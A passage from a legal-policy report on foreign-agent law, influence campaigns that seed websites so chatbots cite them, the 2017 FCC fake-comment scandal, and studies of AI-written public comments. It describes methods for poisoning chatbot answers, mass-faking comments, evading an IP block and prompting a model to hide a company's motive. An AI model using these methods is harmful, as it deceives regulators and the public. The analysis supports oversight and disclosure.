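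Whether the firm has to register then depends on why the client opposes the regulation. Suppose the company sells steel in the United States and the regulation would raise its costs. If its managers ordered the campaign for that reason alone, the second commercial exemption probably applies. But if the ministry that owns the company ordered the campaign to support the ministry's own trade negotiations, the exemption does not apply. The emails could be identical in both cases, so an aide who received one would have no way to tell which case it was.

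If automation lets a firm's supervisor spend only 10 percent of her time on lobbying, and the firm therefore does not register as a lobbyist, it cannot use the lobbying exemption. If the commercial exemption also fails, the firm must meet the duties of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which are heavier than those of lobbying registration. The firm might register as a lobbyist voluntarily, but that would not help if the foreign government is the principal beneficiary.

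A registered firm would then have to label what it sends. Software can easily add the same two sentences to 20,000 comments, which arguably makes compliance easier than it was for a human staff. But if a comment appeared under a Nebraska farmer's name, a label stating that a software firm distributed it for a foreign state company would immediately expose the false attribution. A firm that wanted the comments to look like independent public opinion would leave the label off, violating FARA as well as misusing people's names.

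### Vendors and subcontractors

The better reading is that the developer of the firm's language model does not become an agent by supplying a general tool. Work counts as political activity only if the person doing it intends to influence policy or the public, or believes the work will do so. A vendor that sells the same subscription to thousands of customers and knows nothing of the campaign has no such intention or belief. The definitions of the other activities that trigger registration, such as acting as a publicity agent, do not all mention intention, but Covington reports that the Justice Department has narrowed other triggers by reading the definition of political activities into them.

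A vendor may have to register if it works on the campaign itself. If it helps choose the audience, writes the instructions for the AI agents or adjusts the system to favor the client's message, it is doing the advocacy at someone's request. It does not need to have created the message. In 2019 a federal court in Florida held that a company that had agreed to broadcast radio programs from a foreign government-owned news agency was a publicity agent and had to register. A company that contracts to run a foreign government's persuasion software would have trouble distinguishing itself from that broadcaster, but a developer would not if someone else's contractor merely used its model.

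Some technical subcontractors do register. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that in July 2026 a "Digital Strategist" working for Piro, a New York media company with a contract to promote Israel's message, registered in his own name and disclosed a flat fee of $50,000. Disclosure can therefore extend to the people who handle distribution as well as those who sign the contract.

### Clock Tower X

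The best-documented case of a registered agent trying to influence AI systems is Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Parscale registered on September 18, 2025 for a $6 million contract on behalf of Israel, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025). The firm worked through the German branch of Havas, a French advertising group, and the definition of an agent covers work done through this kind of intermediary.

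Responsible Statecraft reported that the contract called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". That meant the firm would publish material online in the hope that chatbots would absorb or cite it when users asked about Israel. At least 80 percent of the content was to suit young audiences, and the target was 50 million impressions a month. The firm would also use MarketBrew AI, a program that predicts how search engines will rank a page.

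Trying to change a chatbot's answers is an unusual form of advocacy because the immediate audience is software, but it still fits the Act easily. The purpose is to influence the people who read the answers, and the Act's definition of "political activities" covers attempts to influence any section of the US public "in any way".

Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* described a December 2025 filing that raised the contract to $9 million. It also identified nine brands that Clock Tower X used to distribute its material, including Econora, on trade, and Justorium, on law. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* later counted at least 11 websites. Each looked like an independent organization at first glance but carried a statement that Clock Tower X ran it for Israel. Parscale told the newspaper that it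 had not uncovered anything, because his filings already disclosed the websites and the work.

A U.S. Department of Justice index lists 38 filings of informational materials by the firm between May 29 and August 2, 2026, and eight short forms for individuals from mid-May to the end of July. Anyone can read the articles, see who worked on the account and find out what Israel paid. Journalists learned of the plan to influence chatbots because the contract was filed under the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

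The amount of detail in a filing depends on what the parties write down. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new contract worth $4.5 million a month from April through October, or $31.5 million in all. The contract is dated June 2, two months after the payments begin. Under the form's instruction to "describe fully the nature and method of performance", the firm wrote, "Monthly fee for services." Elsewhere it described the work as strategic communications, planning and media services for a campaign against antisemitism. The contract lists the payments as "Digital Advertising", and the filing does not mention AI or chatbots. FARA's forms include questions about the means an agent will use, but none specifically about automated writing or attempts to shape a model's answers.

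### Labels in a chatbot's answer

Clock Tower X labels even very short material. Its *Strong Allies. Safer America* (2026) consists of that four-word slogan and a 27-word label identifying who paid for it. The label is easier to miss on the firm's websites. In an article favoring a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel, which Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February, the label comes at the very end, after the menu links and the copyright notice.

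A chatbot can repeat a foreign government's argument from an article without the article's disclosure label. The programs that collect web pages for language models often discard footers and menus, which may include the label, and a model that does take in the label may still leave it out of a short answer. Neither company breaks the rules when this happens, because Clock Tower X has met its legal duty by labelling the page, and the company that runs the chatbot is not Israel's agent and has no duty under the Act to repeat the disclosure.

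Evidence that chatbots draw on the firm's websites is mixed. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them. But by August 2026, Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) was reporting on an investigation by Drop Site, a news outlet. The investigation found that Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini had learned from the sites, and that other chatbots frequently cited them without mentioning Israel's role. The finding about citations is stronger than the one about learning, because an outside tester can see a citation, while it is much harder to establish what went into a model's training.

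A newer site, Piro's Hanover Institute for Public Policy, shows how a publisher can write for chatbots from the start. It began publishing on August 6, 2026, and put out more than 100 reports in little over a week. Many of their titles are questions that a user might ask a chatbot. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found a file on the site that makes its pages easier for language models to read. A detection program also classified all three articles tested as entirely AI-written, apart from the bibliographies. Such detectors make mistakes, but a second program gave a similar result for the 12 articles that Responsible Statecraft tested.

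Hanover openly names its backers, Piro and the Israeli government's advertising agency. It says that it does not describe itself as "independent, nonpartisan or neutral" and that it files every report with the Justice Department. Yet when The Jerusalem Post asked the AI search service Perplexity whether Israel's army was the most moral, the answer relied heavily on Hanover. Claude and Gemini did not cite Hanover in the newspaper's tests. Piro's agreement with its client does not state that the aim is to influence AI, although Piro advertises that service on its website.

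The Justice Department could make language models more likely to read the disclosure by asking foreign agents to put it in the first lines of the text and in any file they prepare for the models. The Act would not require a model's developer to pass the disclosure on, and such a requirement would regulate the developer's product rather than the agent's material.

The number of filings is also a problem. Hanover released more than 30 reports on each of two consecutive days in August. If an agent produces hundreds of labelled articles a week and files them all, the public record will be complete, but few people will read it.

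### GoLaxy and campaigns from abroad

Clock Tower X and Piro are American firms that chose to register. Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese AI company, describe a very different sort of operation. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University wrote in August 2025 that, according to these documents, GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. The documents also described a system for producing and spreading propaganda through realistic online personas.

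The *New York Times* reported that GoLaxy had run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan but not in the United States. GoLaxy denied creating a bot network and said that it did not specially collect data on US officials. The papers are therefore evidence of preparation, though GoLaxy disputes the source's account. They do not show that any member of Congress received a message from GoLaxy's software.

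Even if every detail is accurate, FARA may not have required anyone to register. A company in Beijing that profiles a senator from public information is still at the targeting stage of a campaign. It has not yet tried to influence her or represented anyone before her office. If it intends to do so later, the profiling comes closer to political activity, but the Act covers only activity "within the United States".

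The Justice Department reads "within the United States" broadly. In advisory opinions, it has treated a website as within the United States because people there could view it, and it has not treated an agent's physical absence as decisive. Under that reading, a Chinese company that sent AI-written messages to Congress might have to register. Barry argues that the department's reading does not fit the statute's wording. No court has ruled on it.

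Prosecutors would also have to prove that the company acted at the order, request or direction of a foreign principal, and an instruction given inside China may leave no evidence that they can obtain. If a foreign ministry runs the software itself, it is hard to identify an agent, because the principal is speaking on its own behalf.

AI makes this gap more important. A foreign government that wanted to send persuasive letters to hundreds of congressional offices used to have good reasons to hire Americans, who knew the offices and wrote natural English. Those Americans had to register, and they could go to prison if they willfully failed to. A government that can use AI to produce the letters abroad needs fewer Americans. It may still want an American firm for access, advertising or credibility, but it can draft and target the letters without one.

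### Enforcement since 2025

FARA has always relied largely on voluntary compliance. The Justice Department brought seven criminal cases under it between 1966 and 2015. Defendants pleaded guilty to violating the Act in two of them, and one ended in a conviction at trial. A 1990 audit found that only about half of the foreign lobbyists who should have registered had done so. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, prosecutors filed several dozen charges, and registrations rose. Barry counts 595 registrants active at some point in 2025, up from 346 in 2015, and 972 foreign principals, up from 545.

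On February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to "conduct similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She told the department's FARA Unit to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance, and disbanded a task force on foreign influence. Paid advocacy for a foreign client, automated or not, will seldom resemble espionage. The memorandum did not change the statute, however, and a later administration could still prosecute some current conduct within the five-year limitation period.

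Saul Ewing found no significant new prosecutions in 2025. The department dropped charges related to the Act against Representative Henry Cuellar, citing the memorandum, and the trial of Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors, ended without a verdict. Prosecutors plan to retry Sun, with jury selection set for January 2027. The number of registrants still rose slightly from 2024 to 2025. Covington put it at about 550 in March 2026, but that is a count at one moment and is not comparable with Barry's annual total.

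President Trump partly reversed direction in September 2025. In a memorandum, he ordered terrorism investigators to look for violations of the Act by nonprofit groups and people with foreign ties whom the memorandum describes as supporting domestic terrorism. The order had led to no prosecutions by May 2026. It does not address covert software campaigns, and it does little to reassure groups that fear selective enforcement.

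Civil enforcement is weaker than the February memorandum might suggest. The department can ask a court to order an agent to register or stop working for the principal. But in *Attorney General v. Wynn* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the duty to register ends when the agent stops acting for the principal. The department had sued Steve Wynn, a casino developer, to make him register for work it said he had done for China. Other appeals courts do not have to follow the ruling, but it is influential.

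This is a serious weakness when a campaign is automated, because it can be over quickly. The invented firm needs one quarter at most. If it finished in March and a journalist found out in June, a court that followed *Wynn* could not order it to register. The department could then only bring a criminal case, which its own policy discourages and which would require proof that the firm knew its conduct was unlawful. The Foreign Agents Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill from 2025, would let the Attorney General require registration after the work has ended.

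A rule the department proposed in January 2025 would require more agents to register. It would remove the word "directly" from one of the commercial exemptions, so an agent who promotes a foreign government's interests even indirectly would lose that exemption. It would also deny the second exemption in four situations, including when a foreign government directly or indirectly supervises or finances the activity. The state-owned steel company in the example above would be much less likely to qualify. In September 2025 the department withdrew more than 50 other regulatory proposals but left this one pending, and it has since given little indication of what it will do.

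Six states (Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Texas) have adopted their own laws resembling FARA. Most of these laws single out countries that the federal government has designated as adversaries or otherwise hostile, so a firm that lobbies in Texas for China might have to register with the state. None of these laws makes it easier to find an operator overseas.

### *Meese v. Keene* and the objection to vagueness

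The leading Supreme Court decision on the Act's labels is *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, which the Justice Department had labeled "political propaganda", the term the Act then used. Keene argued that the label would damage his reputation and so burdened his freedom of speech.

The Court ruled against him by five votes to three. It accepted that he had suffered enough of an injury to sue, but held that the statute used "political propaganda" in a neutral sense that included accurate advocacy. The law required extra information that could help viewers judge the films, and anyone who showed them was free to add an explanation. It did not ban the films or change their content. The dissenters thought the government was attaching a term of disapproval to lawful speech. Congress later accepted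 part of that view when it replaced "political propaganda" with "informational materials".

The decision supports mandatory labels for foreign advocacy, including advocacy written by software, because its reasoning does not depend on how the material was produced. It is less helpful on who has to register, because Keene objected to a phrase, not to the breadth of the word "request".

Critics focus on the Act's breadth. Barry repeats an example in which a friend in France asks an American for her views on US trade policy, and she arguably becomes a foreign agent by answering. Nobody expects a prosecution over such a call, but critics worry that such a broad law lets officials choose whom to pursue. In 1951 the government prosecuted the civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois under the Act after he circulated a peace petition for a French organization. The court acquitted him, but the case ruined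 his career. A small human rights group today might drop a joint project with a foreign partner rather than risk an investigation or the label of foreign agent.

Defenders of the Act reply that it bans no speech and that criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. In 1972 a federal court in New York rejected a broad challenge from an Irish American group, holding that the government's interest in conducting foreign relations and protecting national security outweighed any burden on the group's members. Courts have since developed more demanding tests for disclosure laws. People who are unsure how the Act applies to them can also ask the Justice Department for an opinion, but this became a weaker defense of the Act in late 2025, when the department published 17 opinions and then took them down.

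The objection is strongest against the Act's coverage of unpaid and informal requests, which matter least for automated advocacy. Clock Tower X had a written contract and a monthly fee, and so would the firm in the invented campaign. Congress could limit the Act to people who work for pay or under a foreign principal's actual direction and still cover both. Barry recommends narrower definitions along these lines and a separate law on foreign digital misinformation. That law would be harder to write because it would have to deal with operators who are outside the country and do not want to identify themselves.

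## The 2017 net neutrality comments and how the fakes were punished

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which forbid internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging extra for faster delivery. New York Attorney General Letitia James concluded in a May 2021 report, quoted by Law & Crime, that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. In 2021 and 2023 six marketing companies agreed to pay a total of about $5 million. The broadband companies that funded the largest campaign paid no penalty.

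All this happened before language models could write a convincing comment. The fakers used lists of names, a website that generates fake identities and simple programs that swap one phrase for another. Even so, an industry group's $4.2 million campaign produced 8.5 million fake comments at about 50 cents each, a sixth of the price per message in the invented campaign.

### Two ways to fake a comment

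The industry group was Broadband for America, whose members included AT&T, Comcast and Charter. Its organizers hoped to give FCC chairman Ajit Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, in the words of a March 2017 email. Three of the country's largest broadband companies supplied most of the money, according to Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*, but the Attorney General did not name the companies.

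To find supporters, the campaign used lead generators, businesses that collect people's contact details and sell them to companies looking for customers. The main technique was co-registration. A website offers a reward, such as a discounted children's movie or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product, in exchange for personal information, and shows other advertisers' offers alongside it. Here, one of those offers was an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality. The organizers expected nearly 80 percent of their comments to come from co-registration and the rest from ordinary online ads.

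Nearly all the lead generators made up the responses to the invitation. If people had actually accepted it, this would have been a normal mass comment campaign. The Attorney General said that Fluent, which was responsible for about 4.8 million comments, "never asked a single person for their consent". Other firms copied names and addresses they had bought or collected months or years earlier and claimed that these people had joined, according to New Statesman (2021).

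A 19-year-old computer science student in California produced most of the fake comments supporting net neutrality. TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021) describes how the student filed 7.7 million of them by combining a fake-name website with a disposable email service. Another 1.6 million came from sources investigators could not trace, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The total was 9.3 million, slightly more than the industry's 8.5 million.

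A fake comment filed under a real person's name wrongs that person as well as misleading the agency. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* reports that Sarah Reeves of Oregon found a comment in her mother's name on the FCC's website, though her mother had died more than a year before it appeared. Reeves also found a comment in her own name opposing net neutrality, which she strongly supported.

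### How investigators detected the fakes

The student's comments were the easiest to spot. Nearly 8 million copies of a single sentence used email addresses from the same disposable email service, and many listed a street that did not exist in the city given.

The industry's fakes were harder to detect. Jeff Kao, a data scientist and former clerk to an FCC commissioner who supported net neutrality, explained his method in HackerNoon's *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017). He first removed exact duplicates, which left about 2.96 million unique texts. He then represented each text's meaning as a list of numbers, calculated by averaging the numbers for its words, and used a program to group texts with similar numbers.

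The largest group favoring repeal contained 1.3 million comments. A program had filled a template with synonyms, so almost every comment had its own wording, but they all made the same points in the same order. One comment might praise "a free-market framework" where another had "a hands-off policy". Quartz calculated that a template with about 20 slots and three options for each allows about 3.5 billion combinations. Kao told Quartz that he could write such a program in about an hour.

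A search for identical text would have had trouble connecting these comments. Comparing them by meaning worked well, but sincere supporters of a cause also tend to say similar things, so similar meaning alone does not prove that a comment is fake. The rigid template exposed this campaign, but a language model can write comments for a similar campaign without using a template.

Kao also looked at the fewer than 800,000 comments that were neither duplicates nor part of any group. In a random sample of 1,000, he found three that clearly supported repeal, and he estimated that 99.7 percent of these "organic" comments favored keeping the rules. The estimate is a poor measure of public opinion because it covers people who cared enough to write their own comment and leaves out everyone who sincerely signed a form letter. It also assumes that any comment unlike the others was written by a person,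 which was a reasonable assumption in 2017 but would not be today.

Evidence about the commenters' names has proved more reliable than evidence about the comments' wording. The FCC had let campaigns upload comments in bulk through a file-sharing account, and its records identified many of the uploaders. BuzzFeed News obtained these records and checked the commenters' email addresses against known data breaches. In one batch of 1.9 million comments, 94 percent of the email addresses had appeared in a single breach, at Modern Business Solutions. Media Bridge, the political consultancy that uploaded the batch, replied that a high match rate suggested the commenters were real, since most Americans' details have leaked somewhere. But no other major uploader's comments overlapped with that breach by more than 50 percent. A spot check of 100 comments also found names and street addresses exactly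 as they appeared in the stolen data, including one address with underscores in place of spaces.

Most of the remaining 6 percent came from an older FCC docket. In 2016 about 100,000 comments had opposed a rule on cable boxes, and a year later 99.9 percent of the names and addresses on them reappeared in Media Bridge's net neutrality batch. To get that result honestly, someone would have had to persuade practically all of those people to comment again on a different subject. The Attorney General's investigators later found that an advertising company had copied about 1.4 million people's details from the breach and recycled about 100,000 more, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, which identified the company as LCX Digital. Its batch included the template comments that Kao had found, so the same campaign had faked both the names and the variety of the text.

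Timing can also help identify fakes, but it is easy to misread. Pew Research Center (2017) counted nine moments when more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second, which indicates a bulk upload, but an honest campaign might also upload in bulk. The times at which people supposedly signed are more revealing. LCX had also worked on a campaign that sent more than 17,000 letters to Texas legislators in early 2017. In LCX's data, Texans supposedly signed as often at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., and all 11 signers from the town of Keene used internet addresses belonging to a baseball media company in New York.

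Such checks would work equally well on comments written by a language model, because they do not depend on the text. But they require upload records and consent logs, which a public docket does not contain. The FCC denied BuzzFeed News' request for its server logs, and New York's Attorney General at the time said in November 2017 that the agency had given "no substantive response" to his office's requests.

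### The settlements

James announced three settlements in 2021 and three more in 2023. The 2021 sums come from her report, and the 2023 sums come from Insurance Journal (2023).

| Firm | Fake comments in the FCC docket | Agreed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3,700,000 |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | $550,000 |
| React2Media | About 329,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX and its principals | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
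| Lead ID and its principal | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | More than 840,000 | $85,000 |

The comment counts in the table add up to more than 8.5 million, probably because some of them overlap. Opt-Intelligence and Ifficient were intermediaries that hired other lead generators. Most of the money went to New York, but LCX's payment includes $100,000 for the San Diego District Attorney's office, and Ifficient's includes $21,250 for Colorado.

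The payments bear little relation to the number of fakes. LCX and Lead ID each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, yet LCX and its principals agreed to pay nearly 17 times as much as Lead ID, whose payment comes to two cents for each fake in the FCC docket. In other campaigns, LCX's fabrications went into about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, and Lead ID fabricated more than half a million responses for federal and state campaigns.

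The 2021 settlements also set conditions on the firms' future advocacy campaigns, including how the firms tell people their information will be used, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). Fluent said in its annual report for 2021 that it had already adopted most of the required changes. Its $3.7 million penalty was about 1 percent of its revenue that year.

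New York had investigated Fluent under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which lets the Attorney General sue over repeated fraud or illegality in business, and section 349 of the General Business Law, which forbids deceptive business practices. These laws allowed a state official to treat comments in a federal docket as a consumer-protection matter. The firms collected personal information as a business, and they had used it to fabricate the consent they were paid to obtain.

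Laws about business conduct fit less well when someone fakes comments on their own behalf. The student was not selling a service, and none of the six settlements covers the student's 7.7 million comments. The Justice Department subpoenaed Fluent over the commercial fakes in December 2018, and the District of Columbia's Attorney General did the same in March 2020. Fluent reported in early 2022 that neither had contacted it since the New York settlement.

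### Why the funders were not penalized

The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. But it said their conduct raised serious concerns.

Several layers of contractors separated the funders from the fake comments. In the part of the campaign that BuzzFeed News traced, Broadband for America hired Century Strategies, the political strategist Ralph Reed's firm, which worked with Media Bridge. Media Bridge brought in LCX to find the commenters. Century Strategies' lawyer said vendors had assured the firm that they checked names and addresses against public databases. Media Bridge denied any fraud and said it had submitted the comments openly under its own contact details.

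A client that pays for real supporters and receives fake ones can fairly call itself a victim. But Broadband for America had some warning. In May 2017, the group and its lobbying firm exchanged emails about press reports of stolen names, according to Common Dreams (2021). The comment period stayed open until the end of August.

Checking the signatures would not have been hard. In South Carolina in 2018, Gary Simrill, the majority leader of the state House, received an emailed form letter from a close friend, thought it odd, and called the friend, who had not sent it. LCX and Media Bridge had both worked on that campaign, according to a source who spoke to BuzzFeed News. A client that paid for a million signatures could have called 50 of the signers, but a legal test based on direct knowledge gives it little reason to check.

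The trade group in the invented campaign would have the same defense if the software firm used the names on its contact list without permission. The firm would be in a much weaker position, because it would have sold nonexistent approvals to its client even if an AI agent made up the consent records and no employee noticed.

### Why lobbying law and comment rules did not help

The 8.5 million comments were not lobbying contacts under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, because they went into a public docket. The industry campaign also sent Congress more than half a million fake letters, and Fluent was responsible for 360,000 of them. The letters were closer to lobbying, because they went to covered officials and their supposed authors had not agreed to send them. But the Act penalizes failures to register and report, and has no rule against impersonating a constituent. A lobbying report could have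 accurately named Broadband for America, the issue and a sum of money even though the letters carried false names.

The public-comment rules did not help either, because the FCC had no duty to verify names and email addresses and did not verify them. It also gave people no way to remove a comment made in their name, as Reeves and her sister discovered when they tried to take down the one filed under their mother's. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* that agencies let people flag such comments and ask for their removal.

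A rule requiring organizers to name their funders would have exposed the industry's secret role in the campaign, but someone would still have had to check the names to discover that the supporters were fictitious.

### Did the flood change the outcome?

The FCC voted to repeal the rules on December 14, 2017, by three votes to two along party lines. It had adopted them in 2015 by the same margin, with Democrats in the majority, after receiving nearly 4 million comments. American Commitment, a conservative group, had claimed a "landslide" in that earlier docket, citing nearly 800,000 submissions against the rules, but the FCC adopted them anyway. The commissioners' party predicted both results better than the comments did.

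The FCC does not seem to have given the totals much weight either. Kao, who opposed repeal, complained that its draft order dismissed public opinion because the record had irregularities and because ordinary people's comments "weren't written in legalese". If he was right, the fakes may have hurt sincere commenters on both sides by giving the agency a reason to ignore them.

A federal appeals court largely upheld the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* in October 2019. The opinion spent 27 of its 146 pages on the FCC's economic analysis, according to Ellig's *Implications of Mozilla for Agency Economic Analysis*. The court struck down the part of the order that barred states from passing their own net neutrality rules. It also sent the order back because the FCC had failed to consider public safety, access to utility poles and Lifeline, a program that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor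 households, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC's Net Neutrality Proceeding Too Narrow, Vague to Address Remand*. None of these faults concerned the 18 million fake comments or the number of comments on either side.

Research on genuine campaigns also suggests that the number of comments has little influence on agencies. *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2019) summarizes an early version of a study by Balla and colleagues, and was written by one of the researchers. The study compared 720 mass comment campaigns with 417 comments from companies and organizations, across 21 EPA rules proposed between 2012 and 2016. The EPA acknowledged 81 percent of the campaigns and 79 percent of the organizations' comments, but it referred to an organization's comment 14 times on average and to a campaign only three times.

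The researchers then checked whether the final rules changed in the ways commenters had requested. They looked at five features: who was regulated, which substances, the intended outcomes, the deadlines, and the monitoring and reporting standards. Actual changes matched the requests 42 percent of the time for organizations and 26 percent for campaigns. The final study, which covered 1,049 campaigns in 22 rulemakings from 2012 to 2017, found that the EPA cited campaigns less often than other comments and that its rules generally did not reflect the changes campaigns wanted.

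These figures do not prove that the form of a comment made the difference. Campaigns run by supporters of regulation mostly wanted stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter duties or later deadlines, and the EPA may have found the companies' requests easier to grant. The typical campaign was also far smaller than the one at the FCC, with a median of 408 submissions, and only two campaigns had more than 500,000.

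Organizations' comments were usually longer and contained technical or legal material, which gave the EPA more to answer. The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021) argues that 50,000 identical submissions are in most cases worth no more than one. On that view, most of the $4.2 million paid for comments that should not have influenced the FCC.

But the industry may have wanted a show of public support rather than a way to persuade the commissioners. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that the campaign wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". Such support can be useful even to a majority that has already made up its mind. A study of rule changes would miss that benefit, as well as the effect on officials who learn that some of their mail is fake. Simrill said that the South Carolina emails had "poisoned the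 well", because he now wondered whether each new message came from someone who really needed help.

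## Experiments with AI-written comments and letters to officials

Readers had trouble telling machine-written letters and comments from human ones even before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 a homemade bot supplied more than half of the comments in a federal docket, and in 2020 state legislators answered machine-written letters almost as often as letters by students. Detection software has since improved, and as of late 2026 the best tools catch nearly all long texts that a model wrote from start to finish and rarely flag human writers. They do worse on text that is short, imitates someone's style or began as a person's own draft. They also can't show whether the person named on a comment agreed to it.

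### A bot in an Idaho Medicaid docket

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, by Max Weiss, describes a bot that wrote and filed comments on Idaho's application for a Medicaid waiver. The state wanted to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services took comments on the application in the fall of 2019. A waiver application is not a regulation, but it has its own federal comment period, and courts had already blocked similar waivers in three states where officials failed to consider relevant comments.

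Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states. Before training, Weiss replaced the names of those states, their major cities and their governors with Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that seemed most coherent and relevant. The bot then opened the comment form, entered one comment, clicked "Finish", waited a random interval and started again.

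The bot filed all 1,001 comments in just over four days. After the first 897, the website seems to have blocked Weiss's university internet address, so the bot sent the other 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Its comments made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 in the docket. Weiss put the cost at less than $100, and withdrew every comment on the first business day after the comment period ended.

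Weiss also paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to guess which comments came from the bot. Of 198 people, 108 passed a preliminary test with obvious examples. Those 108 each judged 20 comments, drawn at random from 50 by the bot and 50 by other commenters. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, no better than chance. They answered "human" for about 69 percent of the bot's comments and 67 percent of the others.

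The result probably overstates GPT-2's ability. Weiss had discarded half of the comments he read, and the comments in the test were under 500 characters long. The raters were not agency staff who knew Medicaid policy, and they spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. At Weiss's rejection rate, the firm in the invented campaign would have had to read about 40,000 drafts to get 20,000 usable comments. Output from current models needs much less sorting.

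Some of the comments contained invented evidence. One cited more than 35 years' experience as a social worker in Idaho, and another described a diabetic parent whose children might lose their insurance. An agency that ignores the number of comments and reads them only for facts could still be misled by such evidence.

### Letters to state legislators

In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University describe an experiment they ran on state legislators in 2020. Students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave 12 of the students' letters to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, and had it write 100 letters for each position on each issue. They used a program to send 32,398 emails, some written by the students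 and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators.

Legislators replied to 15.4 percent of the machine-written emails and 17.3 percent of the human-written ones (Blackwood 2023, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*). The gap is small but statistically significant. If half of the emails were of each kind, the machine-written ones received about 300 fewer replies.

On gun control and health care, the two kinds of email had nearly identical reply rates. On education, the machine-written emails were answered slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. They were answered less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but only by about four percentage points.

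Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible, reasoning that busy legislators would not answer an obviously robotic message. Researchers have also used reply rates to test whether legislators discriminate against constituents by race. But an office can reply out of courtesy or habit even if it doubts the letter. More than four-fifths of the emails of both kinds got no reply, and the lack of a reply doesn't mean that anyone had spotted a fake. The experiment also did not measure whether a letter changed a legislator's vote or opinion.

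The comparison is also limited because students, not real constituents, wrote the human letters for the project. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could nearly match students at writing such letters, but not how well legislators can tell real constituents from invented ones. Some legislators said afterwards that their districts were small enough that they could spot a fake from the name alone. Others noticed that letters mentioned nothing local. One email introduced its author as Rebecca, "a single father raising a daughter", which made at least one legislator suspicious.

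Members of Congress represent many more people and would find such clues harder to use. Their offices also now use AI to sort constituent mail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Repeating the experiment in Congress today would therefore partly measure how AI handles AI-written letters.

### A model as corporate lobbyist

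Weiss and the Cornell researchers tested drafting and delivery, while Nay's *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023) tested targeting by asking a model whether bills in Congress mattered to particular companies. The model received a bill's title, subjects and summary, along with the company's name and the business description from its annual securities filing. It had to answer yes or no, explain its answer and state its confidence from 0 to 100.

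Nay tested whether OpenAI models could tell if a bill was relevant to a company, using 485 pairs of bills and companies with known answers. The bill was irrelevant in 70.9 percent of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 70.9 percent. text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, scored 75.1 percent, which is only about 20 more correct answers. The model it replaced, text-davinci-002, had scored 52.2 percent, so the improvement of 23 percentage points was more striking than the final score. The newer model was 79 percent accurate on the pairs where it gave its confidence as above 90, but those made up 433 of the 485 pairs.

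Overall accuracy does not show whether the errors were missed bills or false alarms, and a lobbyist would usually prefer a false alarm. Nay also gave the models very little information, and expected the results to improve considerably if a company supplied its internal data and the full text of each bill.

For relevant bills, the model also wrote a letter to the sponsor. In Nay's example, a letter for the drug company Alkermes supported a bill requiring Medicare to negotiate drug prices, but asked for little that would help the company. Nay then told the model that the company wanted to maximize its profits and that the letter should present its requests as serving broader purposes. The new letter asked that Medicare consider research, manufacturing and marketing costs when negotiating prices. Nay did not test whether either letter would persuade a legislator.

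A letter like the second, which openly names the company, would count as a lobbying contact if someone sent it for a client. Lobbying law doesn't require anyone to disclose the instruction to hide the motive, and human lobbyists have never had to disclose such instructions either.

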